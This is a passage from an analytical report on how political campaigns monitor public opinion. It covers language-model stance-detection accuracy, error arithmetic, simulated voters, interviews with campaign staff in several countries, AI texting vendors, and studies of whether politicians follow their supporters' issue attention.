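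The best language models now seldom mistake a supporter for an opponent. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (September 2026), Li, Ning and colleagues tested several models on two collections: VAST, which contains English texts on many subjects, and ZS-CSD, which contains Chinese conversations where a reply such as "exactly" can't be understood without the message before it. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for "favour", "against" and "neutral".

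| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations | Supporters and opponents confused, of 2,584 Chinese posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 101 |
| Jev, a cheap model built for choosing among fixed options | 77.9 | 58.4 | 373 |

The best system in the paper that introduced the Chinese collection had scored 43.8. GPT-5.6 classified a supporter as an opponent, or the reverse, in only 1.4% of the conversations. The model was weaker on neutral posts, with an F1 of 58.7 compared with about 80 for each of the other classes. Both large models ran without extended reasoning, and stronger models have come out since, so today's best tools may do better.

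Cost also matters to a small campaign. Labelling the 3,006 English texts cost $3.90 with GPT-5.6 and 7 cents with Jev. At those rates, a million posts would cost about $1,300 with GPT-5.6 and $25 with Jev. Jev is good value for standalone posts, but in a heated comment thread it would mistake supporters for opponents, or the reverse, in about one post in seven.

*StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which systems trained on Arabic tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, digital services and women's empowerment were tested on new subjects. The winners scored 0.94 on electric cars and a new school calendar, and 0.90 on women driving, compared with about 0.74 for the best language model that the organisers had only prompted. These scores leave out the "none" class. On women driving, the winner's average over all three classes was 0.66, which implies an F1 of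 about 0.20 for "none". That figure is rough because there were only about 34 such tweets, but GPT-5.6 showed the same weakness. The school calendar was easier than women driving, perhaps because 70% of the tweets opposed it, often bluntly. Tweets about women driving contained more sarcasm and conditional support.

Indirect language changes the kind of mistakes that stance tools make as well as the number. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) rated how much a reader has to infer from each of the 1,249 test tweets in the 2016 contest, on an index from 0 to 1. Sarcasm, missing context and unnamed targets all raise the rating. GPT-4o-mini labelled 86% of tweets correctly when the rating was between 0.1 and 0.2, but only 42% when it was between 0.4 and 0.5. Its typical error with fairly direct tweets was to label them as opposed to the target when they were not. With very indirect tweets it tended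 to answer "none", which it chose 75% of the time above a rating of 0.8. Niu and Zhang tried fifteen remedies on the hardest tweets, including Wikipedia searches and debates between several models, but these mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

The four models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so its accuracy figures are out of date. If the pattern persists in newer models, a change in how people talk could look like a change in what they think. For example, if opponents of a mask rule switched from arguing to joking, software with this weakness would show opposition falling.

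Knowing who wrote an ambiguous post helps most in interpreting it. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could tell if the author of a post was on the left or the right, using posts from an American political forum whose members had declared their affiliation. Given only the post, the models were right 34% to 43% of the time. Random guessing would do better, so either they often failed to pick a side or they took sarcasm literally. Adding a summary of the author's earlier posts raised accuracy to between 54% and 74%.

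The summary covered each person's likely politics, favourite subjects, tone, and whom they supported or criticised. Someone who wanted only better totals would therefore also produce a political profile of each person, which campaigns could use for microtargeting.

### From mostly correct labels to wrong totals

Suppose a tool flags 80% of the people who oppose a mask rule and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. If the true share of opponents is p, the tool reports

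0.80p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.65p.

| True share of opponents | Share the tool reports | Share of flagged people who really are opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 28% | 57% |
| 40% | 41% | 78% |
| 60% | 54% | 89% |

When 40% of people are opponents, the tool's estimate looks excellent, but only because the opponents it misses nearly balance the people it wrongly flags. When 10% are opponents, it more than doubles their number, although it still labels about 85% of people correctly. Accuracy on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the total, particularly when the benchmark contains similar numbers on each side and the public does not. The last column matters to anyone building a list of people to contact, because when opponents are scarce, most of the people the tool labels as opponents are not.

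The 0.65 in the formula means the tool shows only 65% of any real change. If a campaign causes a backlash that raises opposition from 10% to 20%, the chart rises by 6.5 percentage points.

An analyst who knows the error rates can estimate the true share by subtracting 0.15 from the reported share and dividing by 0.65. But the answer depends heavily on those rates. If the tool reports 21.5% opposition, the true figure is 10% if it wrongly flags 15% of non-opponents, about 16% if it wrongly flags 10%, and 2.5% if it wrongly flags 20%. The rates can also drift as slang and subjects change. If false flags rise from 15% to 20% while true opposition stays at 10%, reported opposition will climb from 21.5% to 26%. A campaign can guard against this by having people label a fresh random sample of posts every few weeks, but that only corrects the software toward human readers' judgments, and Joseph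 and colleagues showed how far those can be from the views of the people who wrote the posts.

### Who writes the posts

Even if a tool labeled every post correctly, its results would describe only the people who post. In the COVID States data, only 14% of respondents gave a Twitter handle, and 1,816 of those 15,160 people had tweeted about masks. The mask tweets therefore came from fewer than 2% of the people surveyed.

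*In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* compared its Twitter estimates with outside figures for each state. The share of a state's users who seemed to favour masks had a correlation of 0.63 with the share of respondents to a July 2020 New York Times survey who said they wore one at least sometimes. At that level, the Twitter figures account for about two-fifths of the variation between states. Estimates of how conservative each state's users were had a higher correlation, 0.86, with the Republican vote. A party could therefore use monitoring to locate conservatives more reliably than to learn local views on masks. Correlation measures only whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, so it can be high even if the estimates are 20 points too high in every state.

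Among people who do post, a few write far more than the rest. In the forum that Sucu and colleagues used, 408 people wrote 77,854 posts. Two of them wrote 14% of the posts, while 77 people posted only once. A chart that counts posts gives those two more weight than all 77 together. Counting each author once fixes this, but it only works if the software can follow accounts over time.

Replies can magnify one side further. In the data-centre study by Koyama and colleagues, posts against data centres made up 72% of the Reddit posts that took a side but drew 90% of the comments. The researchers interpret this as greater attention to the opposing view, though some commenters may have been disagreeing with it. They had already removed posts without comments, so the totals were tilted from the start toward posts that prompted discussion.

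Many people also hold back or exaggerate in their posts. *Silence and Noise* (2026) reports a survey in which participants on average agreed that their public posts differed from their private opinions and that they felt drawn to conform. In the same survey, 29% said they amplified their real views online. These habits make a crowd look more united and more heated than it is, and software that analyzes only the posts cannot correct for them.

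Coordinated accounts are harder to measure. Zhang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Wearing Masks Implies Refuting Trump?*, collected 107 million tweets about masks, racial equality and Trump. They removed retweets, the 5% of accounts that posted most, and anyone who had tweeted only once on a topic, which left 29 million tweets. The heaviest posters expressed opinions less often, so removing them probably helped. But excluding people who tweeted only once removed those with the least to say, who may well be the least committed.

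Such a filter would miss fake accounts that each post only a few times. Suppose 400 genuine posts support a mask rule and 600 oppose it. Fifty fake accounts that each post four supportive messages would bring the count to 600 on each side. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how far bots had shifted their totals, which is difficult because researchers rarely know which accounts were fake.

### Simulated voters against real surveys

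Simulated voters avoid the problem of who posts, because the campaign chooses which personas to create, but their answers must still match those of real people, and how well they do varies by topic. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and Hsu, 2026) compared three openly available models with Taiwan's 2024 election study. On questions the models had not seen, they gave the real respondent's answer 52% of the time, within 6 percentage points of a conventional statistical model trained on the same population. Accuracy was 67% on party attitudes but 23% on sovereignty (Taiwan's relationship with China), a major issue in Taiwanese campaigns.

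*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises work by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that simulated respondents matched the average answers of real ones but varied much less. Nearly half of the estimated relationships between answers and characteristics such as age or party differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those that differed ran in the opposite direction. A campaign relying on simulated answers might conclude that older voters like a carbon tax more than younger voters do when the opposite is true, and send its message to the wrong people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore that found simulated answers more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas.

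The most recent of these tests, published by Kumagae and Kaneko in October 2026, matched each real respondent with the nearest simulated one. They scored each model with a ratio, where 1 means that the simulated group covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A statistical model that preserved the links between pairs of questions scored 1.04 on one survey and 1.09 on the other, but it had the advantage of being built from the real answers. Larger models and longer prompts narrowed the gap in some cases, but no version beat the statistical model.

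Llama 3.3 produced respondents who clustered around typical profiles, leaving out unusual people. On the 2024 election survey, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.5 generated respondents whose answers didn't resemble any real person's. Either fault would make it hard to study groups such as conservatives who want strict mask rules. A campaign might still use a simulated electorate to check whether a question is confusing, but it would be unwise to rely on one to find small groups of persuadable voters.

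### Wrong totals and usable comparisons

Errors of this size can misdirect a campaign. A party told that 21.5% of people oppose its mask rule, when the true figure is 10%, might weaken a popular policy or spend its budget answering an objection few people have. Errors can also help a campaign claim support it lacks. The mismatches in the Twitter study were all in a liberal direction, so a group campaigning for masks that published its own Twitter figures would have understated the opposition without making up any data. Readers who then supported masks because everyone else seemed to would hold an opinion that better information might change. Influencing them this way would meet Zaller's test for manipulation even if the group believed its numbers.

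Choosing between messages requires much less accuracy. Suppose a party tries two slogans, and real opposition to the rule is 30% after one and 20% after the other. The tool from the worked example would report 34.5% and 28%. Both figures are too high, but the party can still tell which slogan worked better. Because the tool shrinks the difference, the party needs two to three times as many posts to be as sure of the result as it would be with an error-free tool, but extra posts cost almost nothing.

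Poor accuracy hinders responsiveness more than it hinders crafted talk, because a party that wants to follow the public needs to know roughly how many people hold each view, while one that wants to sell its policy needs to know only which wording does better. A campaign that distrusts its software's totals may therefore still use it to pick slogans.

The comparison is valid only if the tool makes the same errors with both slogans. If people mock one of them, software that labels sarcasm as "none" will miss much of the opposition to it. The people posting may also differ from the voters the party hopes to persuade. The party could end up choosing the message that most pleases its existing supporters, and learn of the mistake only from a survey or on election day.

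## Interviews, surveys and vendor documents: how campaigns use the tools

Campaign staff are the most direct source on whether campaigns use monitoring only to choose their wording or also to set policy, although people tend to describe their own work favorably. McGregor (2018) interviewed 13 professionals from the 2016 American presidential campaigns, most of whom had run digital, social media or communications teams for candidates such as Jeb Bush, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

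### What the 2016 campaigns did with likes and comments

No campaign could afford to poll on every message, so staff used likes, shares and comments as a substitute. When Ted Cruz attacked the moderators' questions in a televised debate, the reaction on Facebook was the campaign's biggest so far. Jack Minor, Cruz's deputy digital director, concluded that "bashing the media works" and called the moment a pivot for the campaign. Mike Huckabee's staff noticed a growing number of comments about Kim Davis, a Kentucky official who denied marriage licences after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. They responded with a tour about religious liberty.

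Gary Coby, who directed digital advertising for Trump, gave the most detailed example. His team's Facebook measurements showed that Trump had more support in every demographic group when he talked about issues and his vision than when he attacked Hillary Clinton. Trump then gave four policy speeches in about a week and a half, though Coby admitted that they were probably already in preparation. If the measurements influenced the decision to give the speeches, they led the campaign to tell voters more about its programme, which makes manipulation in Zaller's sense less likely.

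Minor also described how monitoring can silence a politician on an issue. Someone who posts about health care and finds that 90% of the comments are demands for a single government insurer "might not post about healthcare again". Such a politician drops the subject without moving toward the commenters' position or trying to persuade them.

The numbers did not change a policy in any of these examples. But McGregor mostly spoke to people who worked in communications, and policy advisers might have given different accounts.

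Companies selling social listening and sentiment analysis tools approached the campaigns, but few campaigns used them routinely. Hector Sigala, Sanders's social media director, said his team did not need them because it was already reading posts around the clock. The Clinton campaign bought listening software, and its staff created "alter ego" Facebook accounts to get into circles they did not belong to.

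Some candidates read the comments themselves. Vincent Harris, Rand Paul's digital director, warned that politicians can mistake praise from their own followers for public approval. None of the campaigns had a method for combining social media data with polls. In *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, McGregor still sees some value in the comments, because surveys miss the social and public side of how people form opinions. Surveys may miss this, but a candidate's own Facebook page is a poor place to observe it.

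### Displaying support to journalists

Bush's communications team also used the same figures to influence the press. After debates, it sent television pundits favourable data, such as the moment that drew the most Google searches. Sigala recalled that Sanders "won the internet" in every debate, though Clinton won the nomination.

Campaigns also tried to influence the figures they monitored. Sanders's staff asked supporters on Reddit to move the day's hashtags toward an issue the campaign preferred. Trump's team matched phone numbers from its texting list to social media profiles and invited the most influential 10% to join the "Big League Trump Team". During a debate, it sent them material to post every three to five minutes by text. Coby said these posts gained up to 500% more reach than others. Bush's staff clicked "like" on friendly comments partly to move them above hostile ones. Some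 campaigns deleted comments merely for being unsupportive.

Journalists rarely helped readers judge such evidence. McGregor examined 385 news stories from the 2016 election that used social media to represent public opinion. Only half gave any detail about their method, and she counted even a mention that a hashtag was trending as detail.

The supporters in these cases were real people posting things they believed, unlike the invented shop workers in the mask example. Asking them to post is ordinary organising, and the campaigns needed no technology more advanced than a list of phone numbers to do it. But many readers would have mistaken a trending hashtag for spontaneous enthusiasm, and because the campaigns benefited from that mistake, the practice comes close to hidden influence.

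### British and Austrian parties

Dommett (2025), in *The 'datafication' of campaigning in British party politics*, describes a plainer practice than the popular image of a party learning each voter's worries from their life online. British parties start with the electoral register, which lists who may vote, and the marked register, which shows who voted but not for whom. Volunteers add what people tell them on the doorstep, and the largest parties buy polls and commercial data about households. Labour uses this data to estimate how likely each person is to vote for it, switch parties or care about a given issue.

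Money explains much of the difference between parties. Dommett examined the invoices from the 2019 general election and found that the Conservatives paid polling and survey companies about £922,000, five times Labour's £184,000. The Conservatives also paid £624,000 to CTF Partners, a consultancy that did other work besides polling. The Liberal Democrats spent £482,000 and Reform UK, then called the Brexit Party, £72,000. The Greens and the Scottish National Party reported no spending on polls. Invoices are a useful check on interviews because parties must declare them, but they leave out salaried staff and anything a party bought before the official campaign.

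Social media data is different because parties do not own it. Barclay, Dommett and Russmann (2024), in *Data Driven-Campaign Infrastructures in Europe*, interviewed officials from four British and five Austrian parties. A party chooses a place, an age range and some interests, and Facebook shows the advertisement to people who fit. An official of the English Green Party said of Facebook, "Their operation exceeds ours in terms of being data driven". Parties can also upload a list of their contacts and ask Facebook to find similar people, called a lookalike audience. A party can use microtargeting while knowing almost nothing about the individuals it reaches.

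British parties spent £8.5 million on advertising with Meta, Facebook's owner, in the six weeks before the 2024 election, and Labour spent £3.9 million of that. Yet according to Dommett, even the best-funded parties tested only intermittently, and parties usually targeted broad groups such as men between 40 and 65. The conservative Austrian People's Party told Barclay and colleagues that politics left too little time for much A/B testing, in which a campaign shows two versions of a message to different people and compares the results.

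Austrian parties had less data on individuals. An official of the Social Democrats (SPÖ) compared the party's first attempts at modelling voters to reading coffee grounds. The party had also bought estimates of people's political preferences from the Austrian postal service. The official called the estimates worthless and joked that the postman had guessed people's politics from the number of Amazon parcels they received.

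Several officials also distrusted the figures the platforms gave them. A Liberal Democrat strategist pointed out that Facebook's system promotes whatever keeps people on Facebook, whereas a party may want to persuade them or get them to vote. The SPÖ official knew that posts about conflict drew more reactions and tried to allow for this. A campaign that did not allow for it would gradually provoke more conflict, even if nobody on its staff had decided to.

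Austrian party officials mostly wanted to use data to learn which topics would start a conversation, while British officials wanted to learn where their likely voters lived. Britain elects one member of parliament per district, so the location of a vote matters more there. Austrian officials also worried more about privacy. One British Conservative accepted that it was reasonable to worry about parties saying "very, very different things to different people", but added that parties had always done this.

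These interviews deserve some caution. Barclay and colleagues could interview only one group per Austrian party, compared with fourteen interviews in Britain. They also gave every participant full control over the transcript, so an official could easily have removed anything embarrassing, including any mention of manipulative practices.

### Swedish parties on message and policy

Interviews in Sweden dealt most directly with whether monitoring changes policy. For *Data‐Driven Campaigning in Data‐Dense Small Multiparty Systems*, Dutceac Segesten and Sandberg (2024) interviewed 15 campaign managers from all eight parties in parliament, shortly before and after the September 2022 election. Every party used social listening to measure the effect of its own posts and to pick up online discussions.

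Nearly all the managers said that data shaped how they communicated and ideology decided policy. The Centre Party's manager called its campaign "absolutely data-driven" but said the purpose was to communicate its politics more efficiently. The crafted-talk account separates the roles of data and ideology in much the same way, but none of the managers admitted that their wording misled anyone.

There were exceptions. Left Party staff saw a new issue growing in their social media data and checked whether the party's policies dealt with it adequately. The Social Democrats said they might change their priorities when an issue became prominent, and during the campaign they shifted attention toward the prime minister's leadership as the war in Ukraine and NATO membership came to dominate the news. The Left Party's check is the clearest case in these interviews of monitoring prompting a party to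 reconsider its position, but the managers did not say whether it led to a change.

Parties have a reason to understate how much they follow public opinion. The anti-immigration Sweden Democrats accused their rivals of being too eager to follow it and described their own approach as "We think what we think". A manager at a rival party who admitted changing policy because of a dashboard would confirm the accusation. The Sweden Democrats also denied analysing data systematically, but other parties thought them more skilled online than they let on. Both claims are hard to check because the researchers took notes and made no recordings.

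The Swedish managers had also noticed that social media and surveys produced different results. In the Christian Democrats' surveys, voters ranked health care among their top issues and safety lower, but on social media safety drew a strong response and health care very little. A party that used only online data would have campaigned on crime and neglected what most of its potential voters cared about. The richer parties could correct for this with their own polls and focus groups, but social listening might make a party without them less responsive to voters.

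### American campaigns in 2026

American parties hold far more data on individuals than European ones, but much of the work with that data is routine. For *Data‐Driven Maintaining*, Baldwin‐Philippi (2024) interviewed 15 senior data specialists from both parties in 2019 and 2020. Party staff mostly described collecting, cleaning and updating voter records, which one said was "not magic" but "just a lot of hard work."

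That work lets a party estimate opinion quickly. In June 2022 the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion. Nellwyn Thomas, the Democratic National Committee's former technology chief, wrote that within 72 hours the committee gave campaigns a score predicting how likely each voter was to support legal abortion. It was one of more than 75 such scores. A candidate could use it to estimate how much of a district agreed with her, or to decide which households her campaign should not talk to about abortion.

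Since then, artificial intelligence (AI) has become routine in American political consulting. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade body, surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026 and found that nearly six in ten used AI daily and more than eight in ten weekly (AAPC, 2026). A year earlier, the figures were 34% and 59%, according to AAPC's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025).

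Axios, in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, reported that 64% of Republican consultants in the 2026 survey used AI daily, against 49% of Democrats. If the sample had been split evenly between the parties, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. Other reporting supports the direction of the gap. Axios noted that the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, while allowing Google's Gemini for tasks such as coding and data analysis.

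*A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, published by Campaigns & Elections, reports higher figures from a smaller survey. Of 68 campaign professionals, 87% used AI at least several times a week, and 74% thought it would be essential for competing within the next election cycle or two. Newsletter writers and consultants who specialise in campaign technology ran the survey online, and people who follow such newsletters are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

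None of these percentages measures opinion monitoring. Members in the earlier AAPC survey used AI mainly to draft text and make images, and they expected its use in prediction and modelling to expand by 2028. A consultant who asks a chatbot to shorten a fundraising email every morning counts as a daily user. The surveys therefore show that the tools have spread, but provide little evidence of whether campaigns use them to monitor public opinion.

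### EyesOver and the advertised loop

Axios named three products for reading or predicting opinion that Republican campaigns were using in 2026. One, EyesOver, scans online talk for changes in mood. *EyesOver Technologies*, the company's business listing with the Chamber of Commerce in its home city of Norman, Oklahoma, advertises the product to campaigns, corporations and advocacy groups. According to the listing, strategists use it to "anticipate public reaction and shape winning narratives".

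Campaign Nucleus, a company founded by Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, sells software for managing contacts, outreach and targeting. In *From Insight to Action*, the company advertises a link between its product and EyesOver as a "closed-loop decision system" with four stages: insight, strategy, execution and adjustment.

If the party with the mask rule bought both products, EyesOver would show on Monday that anger about the rule was growing among shop workers in three towns. On Tuesday the staff would choose "protecting shop staff" as the message and check it against current sentiment. On Wednesday they would use Campaign Nucleus to send it to selected voters in those towns. On Thursday they would check EyesOver again and keep the message if the mood had improved, or change the wording or the audience if it had not, which would complete the feedback loop that the Reagan White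 House left incomplete.

The last stage of the advertised loop is weak because the people who post on Thursday are mostly not the people who received Wednesday's message. If the mood improves, the cause could be the slogan, a change in the news or a fall in infections. An A/B test avoids this problem by comparing people who saw different versions at the same time. Without such a comparison, a campaign could repeat the loop many times and learn very little about the effect of its messages.

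Campaign Nucleus lists five things a customer can do with the combined system: check the direction of a message before launch, prioritise outreach, adjust targeting, move resources to where momentum is forming, and respond faster to breaking stories. All five concern messages, audiences or money. A party could pass the same information to its policy staff, but the advertised workflow includes no step for doing so. A company that sells outreach software will describe outreach, so the list is weak evidence of what customers do, though it does show what the company thinks they want to buy.

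### Evidence for the predictions

The claim that EyesOver measures opinion accurately rests mainly on election forecasts. A month after the 2024 election, the conservative website Townhall (2024) published a column by someone who had tested the platform. The columnist wrote that EyesOver had picked the winner in every state except New Hampshire.

Repeating each state's 2020 result would have given the right winner in 44 states. The other six all switched to Trump, so one correct guess, that he would do a little better everywhere than in 2020, could have produced all six. The 49 correct calls are therefore closer to one success than to 49 separate ones. A later column on Townhall claimed that EyesOver's final scores had come within two points of the result in three contests, including the races won by Mikie Sherrill in New Jersey and Zohran Mamdani in New York City. Because those contests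 were picked after the votes were in, they cannot show how often the tool is wrong.

An older forecast illustrates the danger. *AI Versus Voters* describes how the company Advanced Symbolics built a sample of 288,659 American Facebook and Twitter users in 2020 and linked the way they talked about issues such as crime and COVID-19 to a candidate. The company correctly predicted that Joe Biden would win, but it forecast 372 electoral votes for him and he won 306.

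Opinions from users are scarce and contradictory. A strategist told Axios that EyesOver was "crazy accurate at predicting trends". On *Eyesover Reviews*, G2's customer-review page, one reviewer gave it 4.5 out of 5, while another complained that it could handle only obvious sentiment and had produced no valuable data on political issues. Neither the strategist nor the reviewers offered figures that anyone could check. Public, independent tests, like those researchers run on stance detection, would show how accurate EyesOver is. A company confident in its product could also publish forecasts before each election at little expense.

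Claims about use outside Europe and North America are even vaguer. According to EyesOver's business listing, the platform has predicted elections "from Argentina to Ohio". *Brad Parscale helped Trump win in 2016 using Facebook ads*, a 2024 ABC News article, reports that Parscale said he had used AI to help conservative causes in Brazil, Israel and the Balkans. Neither account explains what the software measured or what the campaigns did with the results. Findings from Britain or Sweden might not apply elsewhere. In India, for example, much political talk takes place in private WhatsApp groups, which are closed to software that scans public posts.

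### Simulated voters in campaigns

The other two products that Axios named use software in place of the public. Aaru creates AI agents that represent the voters of an area, and a campaign can poll them about a candidate or show them an advertisement. Staff load polls and news stories into MiroFish and ask how an event, such as the end of the war in Iran, might change what voters do.

The November 2026 elections gave one outside test of the general method. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated survey data with same-day polling averages in 14 Senate races. The simulated data typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a commercial interest in the answer, but the election results are public and others can repeat the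 comparison.

Consultants and researchers have been cautious too. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, published on election day in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, Greenwood (2026) allowed that simulated respondents may offer some useful predictions but stressed that they differ fundamentally from people. Researchers who met at Georgetown University days before the vote discussed topics including AI's possible effect on how pollsters measure opinion. Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in their account of the meeting, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, that basic questions about the technology's reliability and effectiveness remained open.

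Simulated voters could still change how campaigns behave, because they let staff test an advertisement on a thousand agents, rewrite it and test it again before any real person sees it. Only the chosen version becomes public, whereas an A/B test on Facebook also shows the rejected versions to some voters, and a journalist or a rival might notice them.

### Conversations by text message

AI text messaging lets campaigns measure opinion and persuade voters in the same conversation. A staff member usually writes the first text, which introduces the candidate and asks a question. If the voter replies, a chatbot takes over. NPR reported in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that the bots gather what each voter wants from a representative and that campaigns use this information to shape later messages. Deseret News (2026) reported that one vendor, Convos, trains its bots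 entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points. A bot trained only on one side's material can answer questions about the candidate, but it can hardly give a balanced account of an issue.

Vendors present this as a way of listening. Aaron Sheeks, who heads aKillion, told NPR he wanted "to put the microphone back in the hand of the voter". According to CMOtech US, a marketing news site, his company's product also adds each exchange to the person's voter file so that campaigns can build audiences from what people said. Someone who mentions a sick child while asking about masks could later receive messages written for worried parents.

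Some candidates adopt the technology reluctantly. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lack local consent. He used the chatbots anyway, because his campaign centred on making people feel heard and he had few other ways to reach so many of them. Chatbots may be the only affordable way for a poorly funded candidate to ask thousands of people what they want, and using them for this is not manipulative if the candidate acts on the answers.

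Few people reply, however. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 80 to 125 texts. He also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, which would mean several times as many replies if each text went to a different person. Perhaps the total includes repeat messages, or many replies were too short to count as conversations. He estimated that 10% to 20% of those who engage exchange ten or more texts. That would mean 2,000 to 6,000 long conversations, probably with people who are unusually interested in politics or unusually annoyed. A campaign that treated them as a sample of the electorate would make the same mistake as a politician who judges public opinion by his Facebook comments.

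Vendors disagree about the ethics of using bots to text voters. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly sells texting by human volunteers and so competes with the bots, told NPR that campaigns should reveal at once that a voter is talking to a persuasive bot. He thought a disclaimer would help but would defeat the original purpose of such texting, personal contact. By contrast, *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns & Elections, quotes a founder who sells AI texting as saying that some people have longer and more meaningful conversations when they know they are talking to an AI. He called this evidence anecdotal.

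Even when a campaign discloses that a bot is answering, voters may not know that the campaign will store the conversation and use it to choose what to send them next. If the campaign used a voter's stated fear to time a frightening message weeks later, the voter would be unlikely to connect the two, and the message would fail the hidden-influence test.

Nobody outside the industry can say how common that is. Santalucia told NPR that clients are reluctant to go public, partly to protect their "secret sauce" and partly because they do not know how voters would react.

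## Records of posts and advertisements: who follows whom on the issues

Campaigns can keep their software secret, but they have to show voters their messages. Politicians' posts are mostly public, and Meta keeps an archive of political advertisements run on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers use these records to check whether politicians take up issues after the public does and whether campaigns tell different groups different things. Unlike interviews, the records don't depend on what staff are willing to admit.

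### How researchers tell leaders from followers

For each day, researchers calculate what share of each group's messages was about each issue. If party supporters started posting more about gun violence on Tuesday and members of Congress did so on Thursday, the supporters moved first. One sequence could be a coincidence, so researchers fit a model to hundreds of days and many issues. The model predicts each group's attention today from every group's attention over the previous days. If supporters' past attention improves the forecast for politicians, even when the model includes the politicians' own, the supporters lead. Statisticians call this Granger causality, although it tests only prediction.

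In *Who Leads?* (2019), Barberá, Casas and colleagues applied this method to the US Congress of 2013 and 2014. They collected tweets from members of Congress, the 36 largest American media outlets, 25,000 random American users, 10,000 users who followed a major news outlet, and 10,000 supporters of each party. A supporter was someone who followed at least three of one party's members of Congress and none of the other's. Software grouped words that tended to occur together into 100 topics, from which the researchers derived 46 political issues, including climate change, the minimum wage and Ebola.

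The table shows the model's predicted increase in the attention members of Congress give to an issue, totaled over 15 days, after a group's attention to it rises by 10 percentage points for one day.

| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | 3 points | 2 points |
| Republican supporters | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| People who follow the news | 2.25 points | 1.75 points |
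| Random Americans | 2 points | 1.5 points |

Influence in the other direction was weaker. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention by 10 points, their supporters' attention rose by only 1.25 points. Barberá and colleagues conclude that members of Congress are more likely to follow the public's priorities than to lead them, and that they mainly follow their own supporters.

The researchers qualify the first conclusion. Politicians devote much more of their attention to political issues than the public does, so they make more of the large shifts. The public may respond less to each shift and still be reacting to politicians much of the time. The second conclusion rests only partly on the table, where random Americans have about half to two-thirds as much influence as a party's own supporters. The bigger difference is that the general public pays so little attention to politics that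 it rarely makes a 10-point shift.

The responses are also small in absolute terms. Democrats in Congress together sent about 425 tweets a day. If the 3 points are a sum of daily changes, they amount to about 13 extra tweets over two weeks, after a day on which the sampled Democratic supporters sent about 1,800 more than usual. Barberá and colleagues argue that even a few points matter because getting an issue onto the agenda at all is hard.

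### News as a common cause

Supporters and politicians may both be reacting to the same event at different speeds. Suppose a hospital runs out of beds on Monday. A senator's supporters post about it that evening, while the senator's staff take until Wednesday to agree on a statement. The model would show the supporters leading, even if nobody in the senator's office had read their posts.

Barberá and colleagues reduced this problem by including media attention in their model. Changes in media attention predicted later changes among politicians and the public better than the reverse. The media followed party supporters more closely than Congress, so supporters may influence politicians partly through the news. The researchers call their analysis descriptive because it cannot rule out unobserved causes.

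Who follows whom also depends on the issue. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) compared British members of parliament (MPs) with journalists on Twitter. On COVID-19, journalists' activity predicted MPs' activity. On Ukraine, the cost of living and Brexit, each group's activity predicted the other's, so the test could not identify a leader. A party that wanted to anticipate its rivals on COVID-19 might have learned as much from reading newspapers as from buying monitoring software.

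### Whether parties repeat what gets a reaction

Parties also learn from reactions to their own posts. Facebook tells page owners when a post has done better than most of their earlier ones, a simple form of automated opinion monitoring. Ennser-Jedenastik, Gahn and colleagues (2022), in *Does social media enhance party responsiveness?*, tested whether parties act on such signals. They collected every Facebook post by six Austrian parties and their lead candidates in the last six weeks of the 2017 election campaign. Student coders sorted the 1,545 posts that dealt with policy into 35 issues.

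An issue counted as high-performing if it appeared in the top 10 of a party's last 50 posts, ranked by total likes, shares, comments and other reactions. The researchers then estimated whether the party was more likely to choose that issue for its next post. They controlled for how often the party had recently posted about it, whether rivals had raised it the day before, and how much newspapers had covered it.

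They report that a strong reaction made a party 3.1 percentage points more likely to return to an issue, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. The effect was 5.4 points for the three major parties and close to zero for the three minor ones. It was largest, around 25 points, when a major party got a strong reaction on an issue that its manifesto had barely mentioned.

These figures probably overstate the effect on most issues. With 35 issues, the average issue has about a 3% chance of being the subject of the next post. The model's coefficient multiplies the odds by about 1.15, which would raise that chance to only 3.4%. The chance would rise by 3 points only for an issue that already had about a one-in-three chance. For major parties and neglected issues, the odds roughly triple, so a 1% chance would rise to about 3%. That is still a substantial change, but the party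 would take up the issue in about one post out of 33 rather than one out of four.

Ennser-Jedenastik and colleagues interpret the result as parties learning what their voters care about. Such learning could matter for climate policy, for example. The Greens devoted 14% of their policy posts to energy and climate, while no other party devoted more than 1%. If one of the major parties published a rare post about heating bills and it did unexpectedly well, the party's staff would have a reason to write another.

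However, the total number of reactions does not show whether people were pleased. An angry emoji counts as much as a heart, so a party that repeats an issue may be responding to a concern or provoking the same quarrel again. The researchers also had no data on which posts the parties had paid to promote. They argue that parties would mostly promote their core issues, which would make the effect on neglected issues harder to find.

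### Tone, and talking to the other side

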